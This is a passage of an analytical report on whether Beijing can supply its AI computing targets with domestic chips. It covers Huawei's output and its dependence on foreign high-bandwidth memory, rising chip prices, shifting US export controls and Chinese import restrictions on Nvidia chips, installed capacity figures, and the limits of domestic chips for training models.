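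Prices are better evidence of a shortage than any of these targets. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Huawei had raised the price of a 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about US$37,000). Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and MetaX made similar increases. At its new price, the 950DT costs nearly as much as Nvidia's B300, which Epoch AI prices at roughly $40,000 and which is almost seven times as fast with 4-bit numbers.

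The price of the older 910C also rose, from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000 in September, according to TrendForce. Even with the development zone's full 10% refund, a company would pay more in September than the full January price. At the September price, 64,000 910Cs cost about 7 billion yuan, ten times what the city has paid in computing subsidies since 2023. The city can probably get the chips it needs, but its subsidies will cover only a small part of the cost.

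Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a more optimistic forecast from analysts. But a 90% share would not prove that supply is sufficient, because if foreign chips disappear from the market, domestic chips could make up 90% of sales while buyers get only half of what they want.

Supply in 2027 depends on how quickly Chinese HBM replaces the foreign stockpile. In Epoch AI's model, CXMT's HBM capacity grows from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 at the end of 2027, and it takes five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. If capacity grows steadily, Chinese HBM could support roughly three times as much Ascend computing in 2027 as in 2026. That would add about 240,000 petaflops, but chips with foreign HBM account for 375,000 petaflops in 2026. If Huawei lost all of that memory and made as many 950PRs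 as before, its output would fall from about 870,000 petaflops in 2026 to about 735,000 in 2027, the city's target year. The drop would be larger if CXMT falls behind schedule, as it seems to have done with HBM3.

Huawei could fill some of the gap with more 950PRs, which need no HBM. These chips suit part of the city's plan, which 每经网 reported includes "token factories", centres that run finished models for customers. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of that work, in which a model processes the user's request. The second stage, generating the answer, depends much more on fast memory, so a token factory also needs chips with HBM.

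The shortage would be far worse under a strict reading of "self-reliant". If the city wanted Chinese HBM in every chip it adds from mid-2026, it would need about 236,000 Ascend 950DTs, nearly as many as the 240,000 Epoch AI estimates for the whole country in 2026.

### The development zone's plan for chipmaking

The city can influence supply as well as demand because part of the supply chain is in its Yizhuang development zone. More than 400 chip companies operate there, 北京日报 reported in September 2026. The leading ones are SMIC, the toolmaker Naura and Changxin Jidian, a subsidiary of CXMT.

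In August 2026 Beijing's Yizhuang zone published "AI4Chip", a plan for using AI in chipmaking between 2026 and 2028. Its twenty tasks cover design, manufacturing, packaging, equipment and materials (孙, 2026, *北京亦庄发布全国首个AI4Chip专项政策*). AI software might, for example, adjust a production line to raise its yield or help engineers develop a new machine. The zone will support research on design software, key equipment, advanced packaging and memory with compute vouchers and with city and zone funds. It will also seek national funding.

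These are the right weak points, but the published targets for 2028 are for three to five leading companies and at least ten model applications, not for wafers or HBM stacks. 北京青年报's *北京经开区智算规模将达到10万P* (2026) reported that Kong Lei, the zone's Communist Party secretary, promised 100,000 petaflops of AI computing there by 2030 and a chip industry that is self-reliant at every stage. Research that begins in late 2026 is unlikely to add many chips by the end of 2027, because an Ascend chip takes eight months to make.

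## US export controls and the chips Beijing has installed

US export controls raise demand for Chinese AI chips but also restrict their supply. Rules against selling Nvidia chips to China push buyers towards Huawei and its rivals, while rules against selling memory and chipmaking equipment limit how many chips those companies can make. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues these rules and has changed them so often that a data centre planned under one version could easily open under another.

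### Four years of US rules

The first rules, in October 2022, required a licence for chips that combined fast calculation with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and judged chips mainly by their calculating speed, which ended sales of both chips. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed under the new limits. It reaches only about 0.15 petaflops in 16-bit calculations, a fifth of the speed of Huawei's 910C, but it has fast memory, so it is much better suited to running models than to training them.

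BIS revised the rules again on 4 April 2024, twenty days before the city issued its plan. The revision mostly corrected and clarified the October text, for example by confirming that the rules also cover computers containing restricted chips. It probably had little influence on the plan, because buyers in Beijing had already lost access to the A800 and H800.

In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of HBM to China and extended its controls on chipmaking equipment. US policy on finished chips then reversed several times. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped sales, and in July it promised to grant licences. Later that year, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and more than six times as fast as an H20. The US began reviewing H200 applications individually in January 2026 and approved ten Chinese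 buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

Nvidia has since stopped shipping. In November 2026 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold US$2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the previous quarter. She said it had no current plans to ship more, but did not explain why.

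Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries, and BIS (2026) announced a rule against that on 15 November. Under the rule, suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centre is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. With 16-bit numbers, that is 750 petaflops, or about 760 H100s. The city of Beijing had more than a hundred times that much computing capacity in mid-2026.

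The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence for advanced chips. The rule makes it harder for foreign factories to accept orders from chip designers that the US has not approved, so it may also reduce the supply of some Chinese-designed chips.

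Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its data centre plans abroad, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). A Beijing company that trains its models in Malaysia could face the same problem and might have to look for computing power in China.

### The central government's restrictions

China's central government can keep chips out of Beijing even if the US has licensed their export. Most of what is known about its restrictions comes from press reports, and its published documents are much milder.

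In July 2025, the national internet regulator announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. This was an official warning but not a ban. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November, Reuters reported that the central government had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, not a published order, but such a rule would do more than any city subsidy to move Beijing's state-backed centres to domestic chips.

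Press reports also differ from published policy on the national plan for data centres. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft five-year plan for a national network with 80% home-grown technology. The industry ministry issued a plan for the communications industry in September 2026. The state broadcaster's website, 央视网 (2026), reported in *十万卡集群将越来越多！事关国产算力，重磅部署* that this plan sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2030 and calls for greater efforts to adapt to domestic chips. The provisions it listed include no quota for domestic chips and no ban on foreign ones, though the 80% figure may still appear in a separate document.

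The restrictions on the H200 had the clearest effect. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that US licences had reached more buyers during the first half of the year, but deliveries remained negligible. Beijing then began to approve imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne reported that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without approval.

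### Denial, pressure or subsidies

Those 600,000 chips would add about 590,000 petaflops, seven times the city's total capacity in mid-2026 and two-thirds of the capacity Epoch AI estimates Huawei will produce this year. For most of 2026, the central government did more than Washington to keep the H200 out of Chinese data centres. Hart (2026) argues in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that US controls have made Chinese buyers avoid American chips even when licences exist. This claim is hard to reconcile with $2.4 billion of sales in a single quarter.

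US export controls mattered more in 2024, when the city issued its plan. They were then the main obstacle for a Beijing company that wanted Nvidia's H800s, but they didn't force it to buy Huawei's chips, because it could still buy H20s or rent better Nvidia chips abroad.

City subsidies were probably the weakest of the three influences. The city has paid roughly US$100 million since 2023, about 4% of what Chinese customers spent on licensed Nvidia chips in one quarter of 2026.

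Chinese companies' choices abroad are a good guide to what they would buy if they were free to choose, because there they need no import approval and get no help from the city. They have rented a great deal of Nvidia computing abroad. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told overseas data centre customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Nvidia would have little need for such a limit if Chinese companies preferred domestic chips.

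The effects of US denial and central government pressure are hard to separate completely, because each US ban gives Chinese officials another reason to worry about depending on Nvidia. Purchase records showing the buyer, date and chip type would help. If state-funded centres switched to domestic chips in late 2025 and similar private ones did not, the central government's order was probably the cause. If orders for domestic chips rise sharply around February 2027, when overseas data centres need licences under the new US rule, and neither the central government nor the city has changed its policy, US denial would be the likely explanation.

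### What the city has installed

The city added 38,000 petaflops in 2025 and finished the year with 60,000, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). An official report covered in the government's *Beijing Builds Nearly 150,000 5G Base Stations, Ranking First Nationwide* (2025) put the total at just over 42,000 in late November. That report probably used older data, because otherwise the city would have had to install about 18,000 petaflops in five weeks.

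| Date | City's computing capacity (petaflops) |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 22,000 (implied by the 2025 figures) |
| Report of November 2025 | more than 42,000 |
| End of 2025 | 60,000 |
| Mid-2026 | 82,000 |
| End of 2026 | more than 130,000 (target) |

The city describes the 38,000 petaflops as AI computing but the 60,000 as total computing capacity, which might include other machines. It would still have met its 2025 target of 45 EFLOPS (45,000 petaflops) if at least 7,000 of the 22,000 petaflops it already had were for AI.

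These figures don't separate domestic chips from foreign ones, so the city could have reached 45 EFLOPS largely with Nvidia chips.

Descriptions of individual centres are no more helpful in identifying chips. The largest centre that the city has publicised is the Beijing AI Public Computing Platform, run by state-backed Beijing Energy Holding in Haidian. The company planned 500 petaflops in the first phase and 1,500 in the second, according to Data Center Dynamics' *New public AI computing platform launched in Beijing*. The platform had 3,500 petaflops in March 2024 and more than 10,000 a year later. Beijing Municipal Government reported that the platform completes over 99% of its training tasks, but did not name the chips.

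Construction of the platform began on 15 September 2023, about a month before the US stopped sales of the A800 and H800. The operator may therefore have bought Nvidia chips for the first cluster while it still could, or it may have chosen Chinese ones. The cluster was running before the city issued its plan, so the plan's subsidies can't explain the operator's choice of chips.

The Beijing municipal government's *Construction of Beijing Digital Economy Computing Power Center Completed* (2025) also does not mention the chips in the Beijing Digital Economy Computing Power Center in Chaoyang. It describes the centre as EFLOPS-class and mentions its software, exhibition spaces and plaza.

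Only small domestic systems are easy to identify in the city. China Mobile has a group of about 1,000 Ascend 950DTs in Changping. The Beijing company 北电数智 built a cluster of about 1,000 chips from several Chinese makers for testing, with support from the city's economy bureau, according to *北电数智搭建先进计算迭代验证平台，释放国产芯片算力价值* (日照新闻网, 2026). Together, the two systems probably equal less than 2% of the city's mid-2026 capacity. The true domestic share is almost certainly higher, especially among state-funded centres begun since late 2025, if Reuters was right about the central government's order.

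The largest all-domestic cluster, with 100,000 chips, is in Zhengzhou, about 600 kilometres south of Beijing, as 每经网's *首个全国产10万卡AI超集群投用 全国算力“一张网”加速成形* (2026) reported. Sugon presented the cluster, which uses Hygon chips, in July. According to 中华网's *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (2026), Sugon has begun a second system of that size with a research institute in Beijing, but the announcement doesn't give its location.

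National figures suggest that foreign chips still add to China's AI computing capacity. China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing in June 2026, up 177%, or about 1,400 EFLOPS, from a year earlier (周 and 唐, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*). If production was even through each year, Epoch AI's estimates imply that Chinese chipmakers made chips totaling roughly 930 EFLOPS in those twelve months. Foreign chips could account for the remaining third of the increase, though officials may also have begun counting older machines.

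Installed chips may be underused. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found that use varied widely between AI computing centres, and that those led by local governments or state-owned investors, in particular, could be more useful. Both of Beijing's well-known centres are large enough to train big models, but the city has not published figures on how much companies use them.

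### Running models and training them

Chinese chips are much further along in running AI models than in training them. In *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, Shen (2026) found in June 2026 that domestic chips were common for inference, when a model answers users, but that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on them. Pre-training is the first stage of training, when a model learns basic patterns from huge amounts of data.

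Developers can switch to new chips more easily for running a model than for pre-training one, because each running copy needs relatively few chips and a fault interrupts only some users' requests. In pre-training, thousands of chips work on the same calculation for weeks and constantly exchange results. One failed chip or slow connection can hold up all the others, and small numerical errors can build up until the model stops improving.

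In 2026, the Beijing company Zhipu anonymously tested a new model on OpenRouter, an international service that offers many models. It became the most popular model there that week, and Chinese chips handled all its traffic, according to *国产大模型与算力平台“双向奔赴” 带来哪些新机遇？* by the state broadcaster CCTV (2026). When Moonshot AI, also a Beijing company, released the 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3, several domestic computing platforms announced within a day that they could run it.

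Adapting a model to domestic chips probably takes more than one day. Developers have written most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so engineers have to replace or rewrite the parts that control the chip, then check that the model still runs accurately and fast. The Shanghai developer MiniMax told CCTV that it had worked with nine domestic suppliers before releasing its model. A new model may also need operations that existing chips handle badly, and redesigning a chip takes years, while models change almost monthly.

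北电数智's test platform is meant to reduce this work. It uses software plug-ins to handle the differences between chips, so an application can run on several makers' products. The company reports that adding a new chip now takes weeks instead of months. In late 2026 it tested ten Chinese chips on seven kinds of AI service, such as live conversation and document analysis. It reports that its software raised total output by more than 30% on new domestic equipment. The tests covered only running models, so they don't show whether the chips can train them.

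DeepSeek delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Zhong in Hong Kong's *The Standard*. The FT reported in August 2025 that Huawei had sent engineers to help, but that DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

DeepSeek still planned to use Huawei chips. Hart reported in September 2026 that the company planned to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. They would provide about 80,000 petaflops at 16-bit precision, almost as much as all of Beijing had in mid-2026, and would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Huawei designed the 950DT for both training and inference, but an order of that size could be for inference alone.

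Training on domestic chips has progressed elsewhere. Shen covered five models trained on local chips, and China Telecom has opened a domestic cluster of more than 10,000 chips in southern China. In a CCTV report republished by 每经网, one of its managers said the cluster could cut the training time for a trillion-parameter model from a year to about six months. Even at that speed, a developer whose American competitors release several models a year may prefer to rent Nvidia chips abroad.

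### Do the controls help or hinder Chinese chipmakers?

Critics of the controls argue that they speed up China's switch to domestic chips by pushing customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia to Huawei. Supporters reply that Huawei can't serve those customers without enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and good chipmaking equipment. Both arguments are plausible because the first is about the ban on finished chips and the second is about the controls on HBM and equipment.

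In 2026 supply seems to matter more. The sharp rise in the 950DT's price suggests that demand already exceeded Huawei's supply. If so, banning another Nvidia product mainly raises prices and lengthens queues, at least at first. Higher prices give Chinese companies more money for research and new factories, and more users help them improve their software. These benefits could be large, but they take years to increase production.

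The central government seems to share part of the critics' view. It held back hundreds of thousands of H200s while Chinese companies were short of computing, which makes sense only if officials thought that imports would slow substitution or create a dangerous dependence. This policy hurts AI developers. Gary Ng, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told Shen that Chinese labs that rely on domestic suppliers "may not develop as quickly and efficiently as their US counterparts", though Ng also thought that building a complete domestic supply chain would be a rare achievement in the long run.

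Huawei's growth so far is weak evidence that the controls on chipmaking have failed. Its output nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026 on Epoch AI's estimates, but it was still using a stock of foreign memory. 2027 will be a better test because that stock is running out. If Huawei's output keeps rising on Chinese HBM, the controls will have delayed Chinese chipmakers by only a few years. If it falls while prices continue to climb, the controls are still holding back the companies the city is relying on.
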